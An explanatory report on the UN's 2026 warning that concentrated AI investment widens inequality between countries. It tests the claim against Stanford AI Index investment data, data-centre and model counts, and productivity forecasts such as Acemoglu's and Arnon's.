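# The UN's 2026 warning that concentrated AI investment deepens inequality

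## What is the UN report, and what does it say about AI?

The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026*, published on 8 January 2026, is the latest of the UN's yearly reports on the world economy. Most of it concerns growth, trade, public debt and inflation, but it also contains several warnings about artificial intelligence. The one that made headlines was that AI is attracting a great deal of new investment, which goes to a few large economies and so widens existing disparities. This is close to what the UN's economists wrote but not identical, and the difference affects how one would check the claim.

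### Who writes it, and how

The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) produces the report with UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and the five UN regional commissions for Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and Western Asia. Ingo Pitterle, a senior economist at UN DESA, led the writing with a core team of ten. The growth and inflation forecasts draw on inputs from the regional commissions and on UN DESA's World Economic Forecasting Model, which links country models through trade.

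The claims about AI and inequality come instead from other people's research, which the report cites. The report uses data collected up to 1 December 2025, but its figures for corporate spending on AI end in 2024.

### The forecasts, before and after the oil shock

In the report's first chapter, the United Nations' *Global Economic Outlook* (2026), UN DESA estimated that the world economy grew by 2.8 per cent in 2025 and forecast growth of 2.7 per cent in 2026 and 2.9 per cent in 2027, all below the 2010–2019 average of 3.2 per cent. These January figures were upgrades. The 2025 estimate was 0.4 percentage points above UN DESA's mid-2025 forecast, because the world economy had coped with higher American tariffs better than UN DESA had feared.

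(These figures add countries together at market exchange rates. If one weights them by purchasing power instead, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a bigger say, the forecast for 2026 becomes 3.1 per cent. The International Monetary Fund's headline numbers use weights of that sort, so they usually look rosier.)

War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, and shipping nearly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026), UN DESA's mid-year update of 19 May, cut the growth forecast for 2026 to 2.5 per cent and raised the inflation forecast from 3.1 to 3.9 per cent. In a worse scenario, where oil briefly passes $150 a barrel, it projected growth of 2.1 per cent.

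| Growth, per cent a year | 2010–2019 average | 2026, January forecast | 2026, May forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Developed economies | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| United States | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Developing economies | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| China | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Africa | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Western Asia | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Least developed countries | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

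Other forecasts were similar. The World Bank's June forecast was also 2.5 per cent, the weakest pace outside a recession in almost two decades, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*. In October, UNCTAD forecast 2.6 per cent, according to 程's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *2.6%！联合国贸发会议预测，2026年全球GDP增长将放缓*.

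The May downgrade resulted from the war and its oil shock, not from AI. The war hurt Western Asia and many fuel importers, but the forecasts for the two largest economies did not change. UN DESA expects AI-driven investment to help keep American growth at 2.0 per cent, and it attributes China's steadiness to a varied energy mix, strategic reserves and government support. Anyone using the 2026 growth figures to judge whether AI is widening the gaps between countries would first have to account for the oil shock.

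### The economics behind the words

Economists use *investment* to mean spending on things that help produce other things later, such as machines, buildings, power lines and software. National statisticians count it as gross fixed capital formation, and for a single firm it is capital expenditure. Buying existing shares does not qualify, since that only changes who owns something. "AI investment" can mean investment in this sense, such as building a data centre in Virginia, but it can also mean a venture fund putting money into a start-up, which may spend it on salaries. The UN report's figures for AI spending by country are closer to the second meaning. They come from Stanford University's AI Index, whose measure of corporate AI investment includes mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings as well as the money that private investors put into AI companies.

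*Foreign direct investment* (FDI) is cross-border investment that gives the investor a lasting stake in a business. It is one of the main ways poorer countries obtain capital and know-how. The United Nations also cautions that a new foreign-owned plant directly adds to a country's productive capital, while a takeover mostly changes the owner. FDI estimates can change considerably. In January, UN DESA estimated that global FDI had fallen in 2025 for the third year running. By October, according to 程, UNCTAD was reporting a 6 per cent rise to $1.6 trillion, with inflows up 11 per cent in developed economies and only 2 per cent in developing ones. The January report was wrong about the direction of the total, but the newer figures hardly weaken its concern about who gets the money.

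*Productivity* comes in two versions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that remains after one has accounted for extra labour and extra capital:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours worked)

Suppose that output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and that capital earns a third of national income. Labour productivity then rises by about 2 per cent, but total factor productivity rises by only 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 per cent. A country that builds many data centres can raise labour productivity by having more equipment per worker, but its total factor productivity rises only if it gets more output from the same capital and labour.

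*Convergence* means that poorer countries catch up with richer ones in income per person. They are still far behind, and the United Nations puts labour productivity in developing economies at around a quarter of the level in developed ones. Total growth can overstate their progress because populations grow too. The January forecast for Latin America in 2026 was 2.3 per cent growth in total but 1.7 per cent per person. That is roughly the pace of the developed economies, so it would close very little of the gap.

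According to the January report, convergence slowed markedly in 2022–2025 compared with the two decades before. Incomes were still converging, but the gap between two countries can shrink as a ratio while growing in dollars. If a country with an income of $5,000 per person grows by 4 per cent and one with $50,000 grows by 1.5 per cent, the poorer country gains $200 per person and the richer one $750. The UN's economists write that disparities are getting worse, but they do not specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference in dollars.

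All of this concerns *inequality between countries*, the differences in average income from one country to another. *Inequality within countries*, the differences in income among people in the same country, can move the other way. If a poor country grows fast and most of the new income goes to its richest tenth, inequality between countries falls while inequality within that country rises.

UN DESA sorts economies into developed economies, economies in transition (mostly former Soviet republics and parts of South-Eastern Europe) and developing economies. China and Singapore both count as developing. Singapore also belongs to the UN's group of small island developing States, and its economy is large enough to raise or lower that group's average growth by itself. The least developed countries (LDCs), the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable, are a subset of the developing group.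 These labels do not fit AI very well. If the money goes mainly to the United States and China, the developing group includes both a main recipient and many countries that lack such investment.

### Four strengths of wording

The United Nations makes its boldest statement in the executive summary, where it describes a wave of investment and innovation that remains "heavily concentrated in a few major economies", "leaving many countries behind and exacerbating existing disparities". It claims this is happening now, without qualifying the sentence with "may" or "could".

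The claim also covers AI, clean energy technologies, digital infrastructure and critical minerals together, although investment in them does not all go to the same places. Copper and cobalt have to be mined where the deposits are, and UN DESA notes in chapter I that new money is flowing into mineral projects in Chile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. UNCTAD's acting head, Pedro Manuel Moreno, also treated minerals as an exception in October. 程 reports him saying that about 70 per cent of investment in the other strategic sectors comes from developed countries, whereas developing countries lead in critical minerals but find it hard to capture more of the value. Because the claim can be true of the four sectors overall and false of any one of them, it cannot settle much about AI.

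The executive summary later has a separate passage on AI, where the claim is softer. UN DESA predicts that "significant country divergences are likely to emerge" because countries differ in technological readiness, digital infrastructure and capacity to invest.

Chapter I is more careful. Its opening pages describe the scale and timing of any productivity gains as highly uncertain and add that the benefits "may be unevenly distributed, deepening existing structural inequalities". The argument for this comes later, in the discussion of investment. The United States accounted for roughly 72.5 per cent of corporate AI spending in 2024, and the chapter says this concentration suggests that the gains "could be unevenly distributed". The spending share is measured, but the chapter infers where the benefits will end up from where firms spend the money, and it rightly presents this as an inference.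 Most countries build no jet engines and still gain from air travel, so the inference needs a reason why AI should be different.

Chapter I also provides no evidence for the word "exacerbating". It documents the slowdown in convergence, but in that passage UN DESA singles out the least developed and conflict-affected countries and does not mention AI. The most likely explanation seems to be that the executive summary left out the chapter's qualifications, as summaries often do. Chapter I is the better guide to the UN's considered view.

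The chapter is more definite about some effects of AI on inequality within countries than about others. It says AI and automation "may" reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It describes the effect on overall employment so far as "relatively modest", though early-career workers look more vulnerable. It is firmer in concluding that AI will not make workers better off by itself and that some will gain more than others, and in predicting that demand from data centres will sharply raise electricity prices for households and businesses.

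The best-known warning about finance comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who writes in the foreword to the UN report that rapid investment in AI is "creating fears of a financial bubble" that could spill across the world economy. He is reporting a fear, not forecasting a crash. In chapter I, UN DESA goes a little further, calling technology shares increasingly overstretched and at risk of a disorderly fall.

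### How it became a story about AI alone

The United Nations (2026) was the first to leave out clean energy and minerals, in its press release of 8 January, which said that the potential gains from AI "are likely to be unevenly distributed". As a statement about countries, this is firmer than anything in chapter I, which uses only "may" and "could" on that point, although the executive summary's "likely to emerge" partly supports it. UN News' *Global economy shows signs of steady but subdued growth* (2026) repeated the point almost unchanged, well down in a story about economic growth.

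The headline of *AI investment is reshaping world economy* (2026), from the Indian news site Firstpost, also reads "only a few countries are capturing gains". This turns the UN's statement about where investment takes place into a claim about who is already profiting. Firstpost included most of the UN's sentence in the second paragraph, so a patient reader could have spotted the difference. Its opening line goes further, claiming that AI is largely driving global investment and productivity "at the moment". UN DESA wrote nearly the opposite. It found that global investment was subdued in 2025, with AI a area of strength, and that economy-wide effects on productivity are "not yet clearly visible".

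Plenty of coverage led with growth rather than AI's effect on inequality. The Tribune's *Global economy resilient, but trade tensions, fiscal strains cloud outlook* (2026), a wire story from the agency ANI, opened with the growth forecast. New Kerala (2026) ran the same story under the same headline, with a summary that stated flatly that AI is creating "financial risks and unevenly distributed gains". Even the Third World Network, a development advocacy group concerned with gaps between countries, led with growth. Its story, by Raja (2026), was headlined "Global economy stays resilient, but tariff pressures cloud outlook".

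In its mid-year update in May, the United Nations says strong productivity gains from AI could boost growth but warns that they "risk being concentrated in developed economies", which would widen global inequalities. It adds, as it did not in the January report, that outcomes vary a lot among countries at similar income levels and that people in some middle-income economies are already taking up AI quickly. In the accompanying press release, the United Nations (2026) again replaces "risk" with "likely", and it changes "developed economies" to "a limited number of countries". The second change is arguably an improvement, since the new wording could include China.

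### What there is to test

Four separate claims run together in all this, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The UN report states as fact that investment in AI is concentrated in a few countries. Readers can check this by adding up the money, once they decide whether to count investments in AI companies or spending on buildings and chips.

Another claim is that the concentration will widen the gap between countries. This forecast needs an explanation of how that would happen, as well as a figure for how concentrated investment is. It could be wrong even if all AI investment went to California, as long as the resulting tools were cheap and useful in Dhaka.

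The claim that AI increases inequality within countries hardly depends on where the investment goes. Clerks can lose work to foreign software, and owners of capital can gain at workers' expense in a country with almost no AI industry. The effect on electricity bills is more local because it depends on where the data centres are.

The claim about financial markets concerns what happens if the boom ends badly. Countries that received almost none of the investment might still suffer, through higher borrowing costs and weaker demand for their exports. Share prices could collapse even if AI eventually delivers everything investors hope for, because it might take longer than they expected when they bought their shares.

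## How concentrated is investment in AI?

The UN report's main evidence that AI investment is concentrated is a single figure, which puts the American share of "global corporate AI spending" at roughly 72.5 per cent in 2024. The figure is about right for one kind of AI investment, though not the kind the label suggests. The American share of the investment it does describe rose to about 83 per cent in 2025. Measures that include Chinese state money, data centres or the number of companies mostly give lower American shares, but the United States still ranks first on all of them.

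### Where the 72.5 per cent comes from

In chapter I, the United Nations charts global corporate investment in AI at $87 billion in 2022, $93.1 billion in 2023 and $150.6 billion in 2024, citing three successive editions of the AI Index. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes the Index every year, using data from Quid, an analytics company that tracks more than 8 million businesses. Quid's *private investment* series covers financing rounds, such as venture capital or private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Its *corporate investment* series also includes mergers, minority stakes and share offerings.

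For 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) puts private investment in AI at $150.8 billion and corporate investment at $252.3 billion. Companies in the United States received $109.1 billion, or 72.3 per cent, of the private investment. The UN's total and its American share are both almost exactly the same as these private figures, so UN DESA appears to have labelled private investment as corporate investment.

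The totals for the two earlier years match neither series, but they do match the sums of two bar charts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) charts private investment in the fifteen countries that received the most in 2022, and the bars add up to $87.04 billion. The same chart for 2023, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), adds up to $93.12 billion. UN DESA seems to have added up the bars for 2022 and 2023, which leaves out every country below fifteenth place, and to have used a figure very close to the world total for 2024.

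| Billions of dollars | UN's "corporate" total | Top fifteen countries, private | World, private (as first published) | World, corporate (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 150.6 | 144.7 | 150.8 | 252.3 |

Investment rose by 7 per cent in 2023 and by 62 per cent in 2024, according to the UN's figures. Private investment fell from $113.0 billion to $104.3 billion in 2023 and then rose by 44.5 per cent in 2024, according to the revised figures in the 2025 edition. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise its figures for past years. Taking each year's figure from a different edition therefore mixes growth in investment with growth in the database.

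The American share for 2024 still holds despite these problems. Stanford HAI has since revised the underlying numbers slightly, and they now give 72.5 per cent. The label "corporate AI spending" is a bigger problem because it sounds like the money that businesses spend on AI, whereas these figures show the money that AI companies received from investors. A reader who applied 72.5 per cent to the true corporate total would conclude that the United States got $183 billion in 2024 instead of $109 billion. Stanford HAI breaks down only private investment by country, so the AI Index does not give the American share of corporate investment.

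### What the two series miss

When Google or Alibaba builds a data centre out of its own revenue, the spending appears in neither series because nobody is buying a stake in a company. This is a large gap, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released the largest number of notable AI models in 2025, and only OpenAI relies on the funding rounds that the private series records. Most government money is missing too, as is what ordinary firms pay for AI software.

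Quid also includes some deals that are questionable as AI investment. Of the five largest Chinese deals of 2022 listed in Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, four went to two electric-car makers, GAC Aion and Hozon. Those four made up about a third of all Chinese "AI investment" that year. The second-largest American deal went to Faire, an online wholesale marketplace. Such errors matter most for countries with small totals, where one generous classification can change the national figure a lot.

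Quid counts a funding round as investment in the country of the company that raises the money. But the investors may be Japanese or Emirati, and the company may rent servers in Norway that run on chips from Taiwan.

Switching to the corporate series would not solve these problems, since 37 per cent of that series in 2025 was mergers and acquisitions, which add little new capacity. The narrower private series is probably better for judging how much new capacity a country is getting.

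### The surge of 2025

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130 per cent in a year. Private investment reached $344.7 billion, up 127.5 per cent. Of that, $285.9 billion went to companies in the United States, $12.4 billion to companies in China and $5.9 billion to companies in the United Kingdom. The American share was therefore

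285.9 ÷ 344.7 = 83 per cent

from a country that produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Going by the figures that Stanford HAI first published for each year, the American share was 52 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. China's share went the other way over the same period, from 15 per cent to less than 4.

Private AI investment outside the United States rose from about $42 billion in 2024 to $59 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 40 per cent. Investment grew 32 per cent in China but only 7 per cent in Europe. American companies received 91 per cent of the worldwide increase, so the rest of the world's share fell even though it received more money. Whether that counts as being left behind depends on whether a country's prospects depend on how much it invests or on how much it invests compared with its rivals.

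The amounts fall quickly further down the list. India came sixth in 2025 with $4.1 billion, which is about $3 per person, against roughly $840 per person in the United States. All the countries outside the top fifteen shared at most $8.8 billion, or 2.6 per cent of the total. They include all of Africa and Latin America, along with rich countries such as Switzerland and the Netherlands.

Investment is also concentrated within the United States. Stanford HAI attributes $218 billion to California, which is 63 per cent of private AI investment worldwide. Colorado, with $19 billion, and New York, with $13 billion, each received more than China. More than half of the American states received less than $100 million, and a few have none recorded, though Stanford HAI warns that the state figures are incomplete. Since most of the money goes to one state, far from where most Americans live, the phrase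 "a few major economies" is rather loose.

The American share of private AI investment in 2025 drops only to 81 per cent if OpenAI's $40 billion round in March is excluded. That round was worth about two-thirds of all private AI investment outside the United States that year. The United States had a smaller share of the AI companies that received funding for the first time in 2025, with 1,953 of 3,499, or 56 per cent. It has more AI companies than any other country, and they also raise much more money each.

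The American share of private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was 96 per cent. The gaps in the data look most serious here, because the same series shows only $1.5 billion for all of China, which seems too low given what Chinese developers have produced.

### Chinese state money

Part of the explanation is that much of China's funding comes from the state. Chinese authorities set up government guidance funds to earn a return and to steer money towards strategic industries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. That $184 billion is more than the $131.8 billion that China's AI companies received in private investment from 2013 to 2025.

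Adding the two together gives about $316 billion, which shrinks the American lead in cumulative investment since 2013 from nearly six to one to about 2.4 to one. The second ratio is only a rough guide, because the periods do not match and the calculation leaves out spending by the American, European and Gulf governments. It still suggests that the often-repeated comparison for 2025, in which the United States invests 23 times as much as China, reflects how the two countries finance their companies more than how much they put into AI.

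Counting Chinese state money would not overturn the UN's claim about concentration. If the guidance funds had spent all $184 billion in 2025 alone, which is unrealistic, the American share of the enlarged total would be 54 per cent. But the combined share of the United States and China would rise from 87 to 91 per cent, because all the extra money would go to the country already in second place. Better data on China would change the split between the two countries without raising any other country's share. The same probably holds for later state money, such as the $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies that China announced in March 2025.

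### What the large technology firms build

Capital expenditure is closer to what economists mean by investment. At Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it has more than doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a chart reproduced in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. All five firms have their headquarters in the United States.

Stanford HAI puts Google's capital expenditure alone at more than $150 billion in 2025. That looks too high, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 to expect between $91 billion and $93 billion. Even $91 billion is well above the $59 billion that investors put into AI companies in all countries outside the United States combined. The Stanford chart can't be used to calculate each country's share of AI investment, because it leaves out Chinese firms such as Alibaba and includes spending unrelated to AI, such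 as Amazon's warehouses. Adding this capital expenditure to private investment would also count some dollars twice, because AI companies use much of the money they raise to rent computing capacity from the firms doing the capital spending. OpenAI, for example, will rent capacity from Oracle under a $300 billion contract that begins in 2027.

Much data-centre construction is in the United States. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced plans in January 2025 to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, and Google has committed $40 billion to Texas.

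The exceptions are large for the countries concerned. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, more than the $15.4 billion in private investment that Indian AI companies had received since 2013. A day later Amazon said it would invest over $35 billion in India by 2030, for logistics as well as AI. Google plans to spend $6.4 billion in Germany by 2029, and Amazon's cloud business has a $5 billion deal in Saudi Arabia. These pledges run over several years, and firms can cut or delay them. Still, a country can look negligible in the UN's chart while getting a good deal of AI infrastructure, because the chart tracks the money raised by each country's own AI companies and leaves out data centres that foreign firms build there.

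Microsoft will own the servers in Mumbai and the profits from them. India will get construction work, nearby computing capacity and perhaps some skills, but ownership will stay as concentrated as it was.

### Data centres, chips and models

Counting data centres avoids the problems with measuring investment in money. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The United States has 57 per cent of the data centres in the fifteen leading countries, so its share of the world total must be somewhat lower. Brazil (197), Mexico (173) and India (153) are among the fifteen, but no African country is.

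The number of data centers is a poor measure of AI capacity. Stanford HAI itself warns that the counts don't reflect the facilities' size or how heavily they are used. A server room that hosts company email counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The raw count would imply that Germany has more AI computing capacity than China, which is hard to believe. The figures do show that ordinary digital infrastructure is less concentrated than AI funding.

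Chips would be a better unit, but the available estimates sort them by designer and not by location. World AI computing capacity reached the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025. Nvidia designed over 60 per cent of that capacity, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Almost all the leading chips come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes Taiwan indispensable to AI even though it does not appear among the fifteen largest recipients of private AI investment. (What countries earn from exporting chips and servers is a separate matter from who invests.)

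Counts of notable AI models measure output rather than investment, but they are a useful check on the investment figures. The research organisation Epoch AI lists notable models, selected for technical advances, historical significance or citations. Its list for 2025 has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. China produced three-fifths as many notable models as the United States with less than a twentieth of the private investment. Chinese developers may spend less per model, and the selection is a matter of judgement, but the simplest explanation is that the private investment figures miss most of what China spends.

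### The wider estimate of 65 per cent

The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), a white paper written with the consultancy Bain & Company, estimates that the United States and China together account for around 65 per cent of global AI investment. The estimate covers the whole value chain, from chips and cloud infrastructure to applications, according to Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*.

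The same two countries accounted for 78 per cent of private AI investment in 2024 and 87 per cent in 2025. The lower estimate is consistent with these figures, because a measure that includes chip factories and cloud infrastructure should give more weight to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, which build a lot of hardware and facilities but have few AI companies that raise billions. Timing might also explain some of the difference, since the two countries' share of private investment was 66 per cent in 2022.

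If the estimate is right, a third of the money goes to countries other than the two superpowers, which weakens the idea that they get nearly all AI investment. The wider definition changes little for poorer countries, though, because the places that gain most from it are mostly rich already.

### Investment across borders

The UN's economists also point to foreign direct investment. In the first half of 2025, according to the UN, the value of announced greenfield projects (new facilities that a foreign investor builds) rose by 48 per cent in developed economies. Foreign investment flowing into Africa fell by 42 per cent.

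Most of the African fall was unrelated to AI. A huge urban development project in Egypt had inflated the 2024 figure, and without it the decline was 8 per cent. Subtracting the 42 per cent from the 48 per cent also does not give a meaningful gap, because the 48 per cent refers to projects companies announced, some of which will shrink or never happen, while the 42 per cent refers to money that crossed borders.

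The increase in developed economies is clearly linked to AI. Announced greenfield investment doubled in the United States, where semiconductors and data centres made up more than half the value of projects, and rose sixfold in France. Renewable energy and other infrastructure also contributed. The number of new projects in developed economies, including those that rely on international project finance, fell by about 20 per cent, but the projects were much larger, as one would expect when more of them are data centres.

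In developing economies, greenfield investment in manufacturing fell by 26 per cent over the same six months. This may be more worrying, because factories have been a common route out of poverty, but the UN's economists do not show that AI drew the money away. Tariffs and uncertainty about trade policy are at least as plausible a cause. Foreign direct investment did favour rich countries in 2025 as a whole, but by much less than the half-year figures suggested. According to UNCTAD's later figures, inflows to developing economies rose slightly over the full year, though more slowly than inflows to developed ones.

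### Which conclusions hold on every measure

| Measure | United States, per cent | United States and China, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83 | 87 |
| The same, without OpenAI's $40 billion round | 81 | 85 |
| The same, plus all $184 billion of Chinese guidance money | 54 | 91 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 96 | 97 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 56 | 60 |
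| Data centres in the fifteen leading countries, 2025 | 57 | 62 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | about 53 | up to 84 |
| World Economic Forum's value-chain estimate | – | 65 |

The United States has more than half of the total on every measure where its share can be calculated, and together with China it has at least 60 per cent. No African country and none of the least developed countries appears among the leaders for private investment, data centres or models. The UN's statement that AI investment is highly concentrated is therefore well supported, and would be even if the private investment figures were wrong by a wide margin.

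China's position is much less certain. It is a distant second by private investment, a fairly close second by number of notable models and fourth by number of data centres. The data are too weak to support a precise ratio between China and the United States.

The evidence that concentration is increasing is also weaker than the evidence that it is high. Only the private investment series covers enough years to show a trend, and it excludes Chinese state investment and technology firms' spending on their own construction. The rise from 52 to 83 per cent in three years is too large to attribute to revisions in Quid's database. But it shows that investors increasingly favour American AI companies, which can run servers and sell products in other countries.

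## How much could AI raise productivity?

Concentrated investment can widen the gap between countries only if AI makes the countries that receive it noticeably richer. In the earlier example of convergence, the rich country has an income of $50,000 per person growing at 1.5 per cent a year, and the poor country has $5,000 growing at 4 per cent. If AI raised incomes only in the rich country, a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years would add $350 per person there and delay the poor country's catching up by three or four months. A gain of 16 per cent would add $8,000 and delay it by about six years.

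The UN report cites only forecasts near the bottom of the published range. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which UN DESA cites in its 2024 working-paper version, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

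If either forecast is right, unequal productivity gains from AI cannot do much to widen the gap between countries in the next decade. Acemoglu's estimate works out at 0.07 percentage points a year. The oil shock led UN DESA to cut its 2026 growth forecast for the least developed countries by 0.2 points, which is about three years' worth of that. UN DESA does not make this comparison, and its warning is more worrying if the forecasts it cites are too low. (A small overall gain could still hide larger transfers from one country to another, for example if AI replaces services that poorer countries export.)

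### How Acemoglu gets 0.7 per cent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email, checking an invoice or laying bricks. AI makes some of them cheaper. To turn those savings into a figure for the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting:

rise in total factor productivity = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

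For example, if bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of a hotel's costs and becomes 15 per cent cheaper, the hotel's total costs fall by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent. The theorem extends this calculation to an entire economy, so economists don't need to trace which firms buy from which. It assumes competitive markets and small changes. Firms will also reorganise to use more of whatever has become cheaper, but this adds little when the change is small, because they had already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs they could find.

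Acemoglu then uses four numbers. The first, "exposure", is the share of the economy's work that AI could do, which is about 20 per cent. It is based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of how much of each task in American occupations language models could perform, weighted by what the jobs pay. The second is the share of that work that would be worth the cost of automating within ten years, which is only 23 per cent. AI would therefore affect 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent, of GDP.

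In the affected tasks, AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs. This is the midpoint between a 14 per cent gain in a study of customer service and a 40 per cent gain in an experiment on writing. But labour is only about 53.5 per cent of the cost of these tasks, and the rest goes on things like equipment and buildings, which AI doesn't make cheaper. The total cost saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 per cent. Multiplying everything together gives

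0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

The first version of the paper gave 0.71 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Both that figure and the later one round to the UN's 0.7 per cent.

Acemoglu regards even this estimate as an upper limit, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and it is hard to tell whether the outcome was good. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to a little over half a per cent.

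### Why Arnon's estimate is twice as large

Alexander Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the economic effects of policies. Arnon uses the same formula, task ratings and 23 per cent figure, but puts exposure at 40 per cent of the economy instead of 20 per cent.

The difference comes mostly from how the two economists read the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and gave each category a score between 0 and 1. A task scored 0.5 if AI could do 50 to 90 per cent of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean AI could do half the work, and left the category out because it did not exceed 50 per cent. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70 per cent, the middle of its range. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. Putting 40 per cent into Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing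 else gives 1.3 per cent, which closes most of the gap with Arnon's 1.5 per cent.

The UN report's two estimates, which it presents as a modest view and a more optimistic one, come from applying the same method twice to the same data. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that the true figure is close to them.

Arnon also estimates when the gains will come, using the spread of computers, the internet and cloud services as a guide. Typically, 40 to 50 per cent of workers use a major new workplace technology within a decade. On that basis, AI added only 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add the most, 0.2 points, in 2032. The boost then fades almost to nothing, leaving productivity 3.7 per cent higher in 2075 than it would have been without AI. Arnon projects that labour savings will rise from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades.

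### Which assumption drives the result

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. How much each input matters therefore depends on how far it could plausibly rise. The table changes Acemoglu's inputs but keeps labour's share of costs at 53.5 per cent.

| | Exposed, per cent | Worth automating, per cent | Labour saving, per cent | Productivity gain, per cent |
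|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20 | 23 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Larger labour saving | 20 | 23 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Arnon's exposure | 40 | 23 | 27 | 1.3 |
| Half of exposed work worth automating | 20 | 50 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Four-fifths worth automating | 20 | 80 | 27 | 2.3 |
| All three raised | 40 | 80 | 40 | 6.8 |

Exposure can perhaps double or a little more, since even Arnon's broadest definition gives 48 per cent. The share worth automating could more than quadruple, and it is the input with the weakest basis. Both economists take it from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They asked when it would pay a firm to build such a system for its own needs, and found that often it would not yet, because a small firm cannot spread the cost over enough work. With a language model, one subscription covers thousands of different tasks, and somebody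 else has already paid to develop it.

No combination in the table produces explosive growth. Even a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years adds less than 0.7 percentage points a year. But that gain is ten times the figure the UN cites, and if it went only to rich countries, it would matter for inequality between countries.

### Higher forecasts

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) compares published estimates, several of which are far above Acemoglu's. In 2023, Goldman Sachs projected that generative AI could raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, once adoption is widespread. In 2025, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, projected a gain of between 0.4 and 1.3 points. The International Monetary Fund projected 0.2 points.

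American government forecasters are closer to the UN's sources. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI investment and use to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* (2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is more hopeful. He expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, but rejects the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley imagine, according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026).

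| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | Gain after ten years, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | 1 |
| Arnon | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| International Monetary Fund | 0.2 | 2 |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16 |

These forecasts don't all use the same measure of productivity. Goldman Sachs forecasts labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so its number would exceed a forecast of total factor productivity even if the forecasters agreed about AI. That difference might account for a factor of one and a half, but Goldman Sachs's forecast is more than twenty times Acemoglu's.

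Some of the rest comes from what Acemoglu leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on why his estimate is so far below those of many other economists, goes through the four channels he distinguishes. The 0.7 per cent covers AI taking over more tasks and making workers better at the tasks they keep. It excludes improvements to work that machines already do and new tasks that AI might create. Arnon likewise leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

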